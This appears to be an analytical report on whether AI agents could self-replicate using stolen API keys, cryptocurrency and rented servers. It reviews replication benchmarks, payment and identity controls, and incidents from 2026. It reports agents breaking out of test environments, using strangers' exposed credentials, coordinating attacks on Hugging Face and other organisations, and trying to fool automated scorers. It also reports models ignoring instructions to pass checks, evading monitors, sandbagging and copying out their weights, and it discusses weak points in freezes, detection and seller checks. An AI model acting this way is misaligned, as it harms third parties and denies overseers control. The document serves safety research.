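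Hodge found that most identifiable x402 spending in late 2025 was speculative, much of it apparently to create joke cryptocurrencies, though there was also a burst of payments to one AI analysis service. In the first half of 2026, spending was concentrated in a single payment contract, and AI services became prominent again only in the middle of the year. A market that changes this much in a year and depends on so few sellers would be an unreliable source of income for an agent that stops running when it can't pay.

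An agent with negligible legal income could still have money, because it could steal some or receive a gift. A single theft of $100,000 would cover spending of $50 a day for about five and a half years. Low earnings are good evidence against a large population of self-supporting agents in 2026, but much weaker evidence that no agent could pay for a server.

### Where someone can stop the money

Exchanges, which swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, are the most familiar point of control because many must identify their customers. They matter when an agent needs dollars in a bank account or a human helper wants to cash out. An agent that earned stablecoins and paid for its server in them would not need an exchange.

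Stablecoin issuers have a stronger position because they can often freeze coins, as FATF's report on unhosted wallets established. Of the $52.68 million in x402 payments that Hodge traced, $52.47 million (99.6%) was in USDC, and nearly every seller asked for it, so this supposedly open payment system depends heavily on one company's coin. An agent could move its savings into a cryptocurrency that has no issuer, but it would then have to find a seller who accepted it or change the money back.

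Freezing has limits, however. The issuer needs a reason to act and has to know which address to freeze. An agent can also spread its money over many wallets. If it holds $500 in ten equal wallets, each freeze costs it $50. TFTC, a bitcoin news site that favours a rival payment network, wrote in 2026 that the first prominent freeze of an agent's USDC would be the real test of whether these payments need nobody's permission. The point is fair, because until an issuer freezes an agent's money, nobody will know how quickly issuers would act or how well agents would cope.

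The facilitators that x402 purchases normally pass through could also refuse payments. If a facilitator blocked an agent's wallet, the agent couldn't use that wallet to buy from sellers who relied on that facilitator. The agent could look for another facilitator or pay a seller directly.

Public transaction records help investigators who already have a starting point. If a victim reports that an agent stole money, an investigator can follow the payments from that wallet to a hosting company and ask the company to shut down the server. The records are much less useful for finding an agent nobody has reported. Declaring ownership of an agent's wallet is voluntary and unverified, and most participants don't do it. Hodge adds that banks' usual warning signs work poorly, because an agent's payments are too small to trigger limits on value and too numerous for limits on frequency to work. A limit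 low enough to catch an agent would presumably also catch a lot of harmless software.

That leaves the company selling the compute, which can refuse a customer regardless of how the customer got the money. Practices differ, and participants in the 2024 debate described sellers who asked few questions. An agent might also get past an online check with forged documents, an ability that AISI's replication tests cover. A check at the point of sale still has one advantage over a freeze, because the agent has to come to the seller and doesn't need to be found.

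### The law on identifying cloud customers

The United States appears to have no general rule requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. The government came closest in January 2024, when the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. An executive order of January 2021 had directed the department to propose such a rule as a defence against cyberattacks. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal also covered foreign resellers of American companies' services and would have added duties to monitor and report.

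This proposal was the most relevant to self-replicating agents because its identity check didn't depend on how much compute the customer wanted. Even a foreigner renting one small server would have had to provide identification, and companies would have needed a way to tell foreign customers from American ones. An agent has no nationality, so it would have had to pose as either a foreign or an American customer.

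Public comment closed on 29 April 2024, but as far as the record shows, the department never completed the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as neither enacted nor finalised. That entry draws on a copy from March 2025, but later events also suggest that the rule was not completed. A draft bill by the congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) would require cloud companies to check whether certain foreign entities were using American data centres to train AI models. In December, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still asking the government to make screening compulsory, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Neither would have had much reason to ask for such a rule if a broader one were already in force. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in compulsory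 screening, since a large company can usually absorb the cost of checks more easily than its smaller competitors.

In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF argued against the 2024 proposal. It doubted that the proposal would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts and went undetected for a long time. It also warned that the paperwork could divert money and attention from finding attackers. The first objection applies fully to an agent with a stolen cloud credential, because the account's real owner has already passed any identity check. It is weaker for an agent that has money but no account.

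### Rules aimed at China

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, did adopt a rule on rented computing power in November 2026, but its purpose was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on advanced chips (BIS, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that since 2009 the bureau had held that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to export controls. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore often rent time on one.

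Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new requirement, which took effect on 19 November. A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed and numerical precision. An H100 scores about 15,800:

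12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

A copy of the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs thirteen such processors, so nearly 60 copies could fit under the threshold in one data centre. An API-dependent agent on a small server needs none of these processors. An agent also has no headquarters. The rule may lead large data centres to check their customers more closely, and an agent trying to rent hundreds of processors might face those checks, but it gives a small hosting company no new reason to ask for identification.

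Congress has considered a bill that would give the bureau clearer authority over rented chips. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says the bureau didn't interpret its existing authority as covering cloud services. The House passed its version 369 to 22 in January 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reported in March that it was waiting in a Senate committee. If it became law, the bureau would still have to write the restrictions. The Senate version covers only rented infrastructure and only customers linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The House version might also cover access to AI models, which matters more for an API-dependent agent, but it would still affect only foreign users whom the government chose to restrict.

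The law on agents' payments is even less developed. Visa notes that existing legal frameworks weren't written for purchases an agent makes on someone's behalf. If the agent buys the wrong thing, responsibility might lie with the person who gave it the task, the company running it, the model's developer or the seller. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent has escaped its operator, because no one has given it permission to buy anything.

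### What a lenient seller is worth

Someone who thinks resources are within reach can point out that even if 95 of every 100 server companies verified every customer perfectly, an API-dependent agent would need only one of the other five. Requiring the largest companies to do checks might not affect those five at all. Rules that covered resellers, as the 2024 proposal did, would cover some of these companies, but not those that own their machines in countries without such a rule.

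An agent that runs its own weights is in a worse position because it needs expensive processors. The share of processors that lenient companies own therefore matters more than the number of those companies. If the five companies owned 1% of the available processors, agents would have to compete with everyone else for that 1%. The agents would also be easier to find, since investigators could concentrate on five companies.

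Neither kind of agent can use a lenient seller without money, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that lack of money limits agents more than identity checks do. By Hodge's strict test, agents spent about as much in a month as one person might spend on a used car, and the published accounts of Automaton don't show that its agents made a profit. An agent with a stolen model key needs less money because it pays only for a server, which might cost a few dollars a month. A single donation could cover that for years. Missing identity checks are therefore most useful to an agent that can get inference without buying it.

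Stricter checks would also make stolen credentials more valuable, because they give access to accounts that have already passed the check. The banned and sanctioned users in Sysdig's research got access this way. Identity rules for new customers would do more to stop agents if providers also revoked stolen credentials quickly.

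## What replication tests measure, and what models scored

An agent with a stolen key or a rented server still has to use it to get a copy of itself running. Researchers test this skill by giving a model a goal, some tools and a set of practice machines, then counting how often it succeeds. Scores have risen quickly, but the tests leave out most of the people and companies who would try to stop a real agent.

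### AISI's replication scores

In its December 2025 trends report, AISI gave results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The 11 cover all four stages of replication. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

Models did best at obtaining money and compute, and worst at deploying a copy on a new machine and keeping access to it. Leaked keys and cryptocurrency therefore help mainly with the stages where models of 2025 already did best. This is a reason to doubt that either made a large difference that year, although buying a server in a test may be easy partly because the seller never refuses a customer.

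The way testers count successes also matters. Air and colleagues cite an earlier RepliBench result in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. It had ten attempts at each task, and one success was enough. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time can reach that score:

1 − 0.93^10 = about 52%

Ten attempts is a fair allowance for installing software, where a failure wastes little more than time, but a generous one for an identity check, because a company that spots a forged document may close the account.

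AISI said that its tasks were simplified versions of real actions and that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate or would try to. A 60% score therefore does not mean a 60% chance of escaping. AISI also acknowledged that its tests may underestimate what models can do, since a different harness or a larger budget might have produced better results.

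### From access to a running copy

RepliBench scores each skill separately. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade published a test of the whole sequence, with over 1,000 runs. They instructed an agent to break into a test server and install a working copy of a model there, and no human helped it after that. Each server had one deliberate, easy weakness. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

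Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT agents had no access to theirs, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore show how well those agents could set up another model on someone else's machine, not how well they could replicate themselves.

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. The number before the "B" in a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

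| Model | Runs | Took control of the server | Started a working copy | Takeovers that led to a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 | 57% |

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took control of the server every time but started only two working copies. Opus 4.6 came out nine months later and started a copy in 81% of its runs. OpenAI's models improved too, from no copies in 47 runs with GPT-5 to 12 in 36 runs (33%) with GPT-5.4. The samples are small, but these gains are much too large to be due to chance. The differences between the Qwen models are less certain, partly because the largest one used a different harness.

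The last column matters most for an agent that relies on keys or payments. Such an agent wouldn't need to break into anything, because a suitable cloud credential or a rented server would give it control of a machine from the start. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues in which an older Qwen model had direct access to the target machine and copied itself in 70% of attempts. The set-ups differed, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the result suggests that a model doesn't have to be exceptional to copy itself once it has suitable hardware.

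Air and colleagues attribute most failures in the second half to agents running out of working memory or transfers timing out, not to a lack of skill. The largest Qwen model's weights came to about 119 gigabytes. Palisade didn't test API-dependent copies, which would avoid most of these failures and should be much easier to start.

Including refused runs lowers some of the scores a lot. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs and started a copy in only 15% of all 82. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124, which lowers its rate from 19% to 7%. Refusals were not dependable, though, because the same model might refuse one wording of the task and accept another.

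### Copies that make copies

A population grows only if the copies can also replicate. To test this, Palisade saved the machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had started a working copy and gave each copy a new target. Again excluding refusals, a copy made another in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third.

In a separate demonstration, researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction, and it spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment. The demonstration shows that such a chain of replication is possible, but it doesn't measure how often one would succeed.

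Even with a 6% success rate, a copy could replace itself by trying repeatedly. On average it would need about 17 attempts to produce one successor (1 ÷ 0.06). Air and colleagues report that a replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If every attempt took an hour, including the failures, a copy would have to survive for about 17 hours to replace itself, and it would need a steady supply of suitable servers.

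### What the missing defenders change

Palisade's test servers had no intrusion detection, no limits on repeated requests and no staff watching them. Defences like these would make each attempt less likely to succeed, and they would also shorten the time a copy had for further attempts. The two effects multiply. Take a copy that makes one attempt an hour:

240 hours × 6% = about 14 successors

10 hours × 6% = 0.6 successors

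10 hours × 1% = 0.1 successors

The first line uses a 2024 figure from Mandiant, cited by Air and colleagues, of ten days for the typical organisation to detect an intrusion. With detection that slow, the population of copies would grow rapidly. If defenders found each copy within ten hours, the population would shrink, even if they did nothing to make the attempts harder. The same model could therefore spread or die out depending on detection time, which the experiment did not include.

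Ten days may be too long for this kind of intruder. Most human attackers try to avoid notice, but a copy that carries its own weights keeps an expensive processor busy, and the owner may want to use that processor. Air and colleagues are less optimistic about detection, noting that large transfers and heavy processor use are routine for organisations that work with AI, which are also the ones most likely to own suitable machines.

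Palisade told its agents which server to attack, and every server had the processors needed to run the model. Only a small share of servers on the internet have such processors, and Air and colleagues think that finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck for self-replication.

Cloud credentials or cryptocurrency could let an agent rent a suitable machine instead of having to find a vulnerable one. According to Air and colleagues, the single A100 that ran the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month. Hodge found agents spending $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402, which would rent three to fifteen A100s. A stolen cloud credential with a high enough spending limit could be used to rent the same machines for as long as it worked.

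### Results for current models

Replication has become less prominent in the rules that decide what AI developers must test. Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the company downgraded it in 2024 and removed it as a trigger in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), one of the safety documents that developers publish with each major model, lists OpenAI's tracked categories as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

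The cybersecurity rating is the closest of these to replication. OpenAI first gave a model its "Critical" rating in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). The rating means that, with the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the model's successor has the same rating. A model this capable may not need leaked keys to get into other people's computers, but the rating does not cover how long a copy would last there.

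The GPT-6 Astra card also reports that OpenAI now encrypts the saved copies of the model and restricts access to them more tightly, which should make the model's weights harder to steal. But GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When researchers asked it to, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors, a skill an agent would need to stay hidden for weeks.

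The strongest recent evidence comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

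Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, longer than the five in that headline, and cost $168 in inference, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The medians for GPT-6 Astra were 42.6 hours and $429. At the average rate thieves used METR's stolen key, one day of theft would have paid for about 170 runs at $168 each.

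Unlike the earlier ranges, this one had automated protection on its machines, but it still had no security team or AI system to respond to an attack. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The simulated company kept everything on its own premises and had none of the cloud login services that most organisations use, so the result doesn't show how well a model could exploit a stolen cloud credential.

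### Whether the 2025 verdict still holds

AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world largely because they were weak at the later stages. By May 2026, that weakness had mostly disappeared in the best model Palisade tested, at least on undefended machines. By December, models could work for 15 to 40 hours without help, building and repairing their own tools when something failed. AISI published many results on hacking in 2026, but through October it had announced no new RepliBench scores, so there is no direct comparison with the 60% from 2025.

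The verdict no longer holds for a first copy, because the strongest current models could very probably install a working copy of an agent on a server they already controlled. It is still unknown whether that copy could start a lasting population, because nobody has published a test in which defenders tried to stop the agent.

The models with these abilities are closed, so to replicate they would first have to steal their own weights or depend on a provider. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. If the four-to-seven-month lag held, open models would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. But AISI warned that the measurement doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps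 that closed models made in 2026.

### What the tests leave out

In Palisade's experiment and on AISI's range, nobody revoked the agent's access partway through a task. An agent running on stolen inference could lose access at any time. Suppose stolen keys last ten hours on average and are equally likely to fail at any moment. About 21% of them would outlast a 15.4-hour job, but only 1.4% would outlast one of 42.6 hours. A faster model is therefore much less exposed to revocation, and being able to switch to a second key without losing work would reduce the risk further. Researchers could fairly easily test whether an agent recovers from revocation by cutting off its key at a random moment.

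The practice agents also had no rivals, whereas a real one would have to compete with criminal gangs for working keys. A real copy would also have to pay its bills and replace lost keys for weeks, but even GPT-6 Astra's typical run on the range lasted less than two days. Twelve successes in a row can't distinguish a nearly perfect agent from one with a 95% chance of succeeding at each task, which would manage the same streak more than half the time (0.95^12 = 54%). If the less reliable agent had to succeed at one such task every day to keep running, it would have only a 21% chance of lasting a month (0.95^30).

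Limited budgets may instead make scores too low. AISI found that standard evaluations cap how much inference an agent can use, and that raising the cap changes the measured ability. An agent with a stolen key that has a high usage limit could make far more attempts than a test allows. A model could also deliberately do badly. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its tests of earlier models and found no sign of this, but OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can underperform without detection when researchers push it to.

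Models are told to replicate in these tests, so the results show whether they can, not whether they would. As of December 2025, AISI had seen no model try unprompted. But whether a model tries can depend on the circumstances. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and others in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5%.

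Tests of whether newer models respect limits give mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases on one test, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A model's behaviour in one test is evidently a poor guide to its behaviour in another. In 2026 AISI also saw agents act deceptively and beyond their instructions on the real internet without anyone specifically prompting them to.

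## What misbehaving agents have done with exposed credentials

Several times in 2026, agents that AI companies were training or testing got into accounts and systems belonging to strangers. In October, the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut distinguished between breaking in, breaking out and full escape. Here, an agent breaks in when it enters an account or system it has no permission to use, and breaks out when it gets past the limits of the environment its operator put it in. After a full escape, which Sourbut regarded as still hypothetical, it would keep running somewhere its operator couldn't switch it off. One can happen without the others. For example, the outsiders who stole METR's key broke in, but no agent broke out.

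### Six exposed tokens in May

The best-documented case involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face users have access tokens, which work like API keys, and some users accidentally publish theirs. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a 13 May training run that OpenAI had given internet access could not find a file it needed. The agent reasoned that the file was probably on Hugging Face, so it searched there using a token that a user had already exposed.

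On 26 May, other agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository, a shared folder for files. One agent then used a token to set up a small program, hosted by Hugging Face, that relayed web traffic. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack, and the agents were doing unrelated research.

The hosted program matters most for replication, because a copy that relies on an API needs somewhere to run a small program, and here an agent got that with a stranger's token. But the program OpenAI describes is a minimal relay, not a copy of the agent. The agents' break-ins to other people's accounts were small, and nothing they set up could have continued their work without them.

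### Fourteen credentials in July

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must attack a practice program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another. They got past both limits and began leaving each other notes on an improvised message board. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, later investigated at OpenAI's offices. They counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

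The search for credentials began on 9 July, when one agent found a Hugging Face dataset that required its owner's approval and asked on the board whether anyone had a login. About 26 hours later, another agent found some. OpenAI says it found 14 user credentials in a public dataset, checked that the accounts could add files to Hugging Face, and posted the credentials for other agents to use. Wijk and colleagues mention only two working credentials. They and OpenAI may be counting different things, but both report that one agent's find became available to hundreds of agents.

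Agents also tried to open their own Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI told the investigators that it had seen none succeed, and Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests as coming from bots. The exposed tokens gave the agents access to accounts that people had already opened.

By 9 July, the agents had a third exposed credential, for a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". They used the account to store files, including more credentials, until 13 July. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to that organisation beyond the use of one customer's account. The incident compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face, according to an OpenAI update cited in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

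Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with software flaws to get into Hugging Face's internal systems, where they took more powerful credentials and some private data. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" once the agents could run code there. Tokens that users had published gave the agents a way to start, though these were much weaker and only let an agent act as an ordinary user.

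About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced for the test. GPT-5.6 agents used exposed credentials at both Hugging Face and Organization 1, so the behaviour was not limited to the experimental model. Wijk and colleagues think the missing safeguards would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack.

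In Sourbut's terms, the July agents both broke out of OpenAI's test environment and broke into other people's systems.

### When the keys stopped working

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. The last took place on the afternoon of 13 July, the day the company cut off their access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, said that the company had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and had revoked and rotated the affected credentials. Some agents were already finding on 13 July that keys no longer worked. Revocation therefore began about three days after an agent posted the credentials on the board, although some keys may have kept working after that day.

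OpenAI took a week longer to realise that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July its monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and contacted Hugging Face, which had already rotated two of the credentials. That match helped show that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, 69 days after an agent first used a stranger's token.

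Monitoring had produced useful warnings earlier, but the people who received them did not recognise how serious the problem was. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised them that stopping it was unnecessary. Hugging Face had a stronger reason to act because the agents were inside its own systems.

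The lockout shows a little of how agents respond to revocation, which replication tests have not measured. Wijk and colleagues quote three agents that lost access. One considered creating a new token but decided to wait. Another mistook the lockout for an overloaded service and also waited. The third reported on the board that a token no longer worked. None of the three quickly replaced what it had lost. This is weak evidence about what a determined group could do, because most of the agents had stopped running about a day and a half before the lockout. They included all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended those runs.

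The agents could also keep planning after losing the Hugging Face tokens because OpenAI was supplying their inference, but losing a model key would have stopped them.

Revoking credentials had already proved insufficient at OpenAI. The company revoked the agents' internal credentials on 5 July, after a break-in to one of its servers, and restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way to reach the internet. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. Revoking one credential achieves little if an intruder can make more, and what one agent steals can remain useful to others after that agent has stopped. The earlier examples of copies losing their keys don't account for either problem.

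### What the agents were trying to do

Nobody told these agents to look for credentials. They were told to use the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the practice programs can't be exploited that way, and agents with impossible tasks usually started looking for ways to cheat. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, but they joined in because it might help the other agents.

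OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to solve the test tasks, but Wijk and colleagues report that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated scorer, which they expected to read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers. OpenAI wasn't using any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

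The evidence for these motives is good but weaker than the evidence for the dates. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and took no payment. But they had only six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

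The incident settles part of the dispute over whether agents act without being told to. The reader who replied to eggsyntax had an agent that kept stopping to ask for permission, but a few months later hundreds of agents were using strangers' accounts against their instructions. Using a stranger's token to cheat on a test is still very different from trying to survive. The agents had no bills to pay and, as far as their reasoning shows, no plan beyond the test.

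The published accounts describe no self-sustaining copy of the agents outside OpenAI. Hugging Face called the agents' remote-control system self-migrating, but the part that moved only passed on commands. The models issuing those commands ran on OpenAI's hardware even after the agents got out of their test environment, and by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all use of the internal model.

### When the credit runs out

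A smaller episode is closer to the problem an API-dependent agent would face. It comes from METR's assessment of agents inside AI companies, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.6's task was to use a supplied password to access GPT-3.5, a much older OpenAI model, and solve a problem with it, but the account had run out of credit. Opus noted in its reasoning that the instructions required GPT-3.5 but that the scorer checked only the output. It then searched online for someone offering a free AI model and used that instead.

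There is no evidence in this account that Opus stole a key. It ignored an instruction, but it did not break into another system or escape its own environment. It found a replacement source of inference without anyone's help, which an API-dependent agent would have to do whenever a key failed. The comparison is limited, however, because only the model that Opus was using as a tool had run out of credit, while Opus itself kept running.

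80,000 Hours sees the episode as an example of the main motive that models had in mid-2026 for taking extra compute. Developers often require a model to finish a task before its credit runs out, and reward it for appearing to succeed. If 80,000 Hours is right, an agent might take compute because its budget was too small for the job, even if it had no wish to survive. Such an agent would have little reason to keep the compute afterwards.

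Money was harder to obtain in a test of another Claude model. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

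In one run, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with a public software library, and to get one it needed a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, and it tried several ways to get money for one without success. It then found a free email provider that let it register. The software it published took credentials from a security company's system, and Claude used them to get into more of that company's systems.

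In this run, Claude had no money to buy what it needed, but it succeeded by finding a provider that didn't require payment. This fits both the argument that an agent needs only one lenient company and the evidence that agents are bad at making money. 80,000 Hours mentions a trial in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to earn as much as possible, and made nothing in any of four attempts. Stronger models have appeared since, so neither result reliably indicates what agents can earn now.

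Claude broke into systems during these runs, but it is debatable whether it escaped its own environment. Anthropic says that none of the models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape, and that they reached the internet through an open path. The company has an interest in describing the incidents this way, since it contrasts them with OpenAI's. Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern* (2026) makes a similar distinction between incidents at four organisations. It says one crossed a real boundary, two went through misconfigured boundaries, and the last had no boundary to cross.

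An agent that thinks it is in a simulation is also different from one that knows it is attacking a real company. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but one run is too few to show that later models are more careful.

### Agents working for criminals

In two other cases from 2026, people built agents to take credentials or computing power. The first is a campaign that Google described in September. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a financially motivated hacking group used a multi-agent system to steal thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

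The speed of the theft matters more to replication than the total. Even 2,000 credentials in six hours would be more than five a minute. The agent in the earlier example, which held three keys in reserve, needed about two new ones a week. If only one in a thousand of the stolen credentials gave it useful access to a model, six hours of theft would have yielded two, enough for a week. The true share could be much higher or lower.

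In the second case, the security company Symantec captured an agent with a decoy AI server in the summer. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent's operators had designed it to search for exposed model servers, use them without paying, and take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, a figure that covers all visitors, not just this agent.

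Symantec's researchers said that an operator could give the model a goal and let it work, so people were in charge of this agent too. Because the decoy didn't run the attackers' tools, the capture shows what the operators meant the agent to do but not whether it succeeded against anyone.

If it works as designed, this agent would find its own inference, whereas buyers of the hacking tool that Bitsight found on sale had to supply the stolen keys. It was also designed to install cryptocurrency-mining software on victims' machines, which would turn stolen computing power into money without a bank or a customer. An agent with those two abilities could in principle cover its own costs, but here the proceeds would go to the operators. Poireault describes no step in which the agent copies itself.

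Both criminal systems were built to break into other systems, but neither had to escape confinement because its operators didn't want to confine it. They may still be more relevant to replication than the test incidents, since criminals have a reason to make their agents hard to shut down and AI companies don't. An agent with enough inference and somewhere to run could keep going after its operators lost interest or were arrested.

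### Whether anything has fully escaped

There appears to be no public report of a full escape as of early December 2026, so Sourbut's judgement still seems to hold. Agents have separately managed several of the things an escape would require, but no known agent has combined them into a copy that ran without its operator. One ran a small program on a stranger's account, others stored files on another account for days, and Opus 4.6 found a free model when its assigned one ran out of credit. In July, an OpenAI agent took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login, so it obtained an outside machine without needing a credential.

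In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR investigators called the July attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. Whether it is the last depends partly on whether anyone would notice the next one. The July attack was conspicuous because hundreds of agents converged on one company. Anthropic's incidents were less conspicuous, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not detected them. The earliest happened in April, and Anthropic found the incidents in July only because it reviewed its past records. A single copy of an agent running on a stranger's account, with no developer keeping transcripts, could be harder to find.
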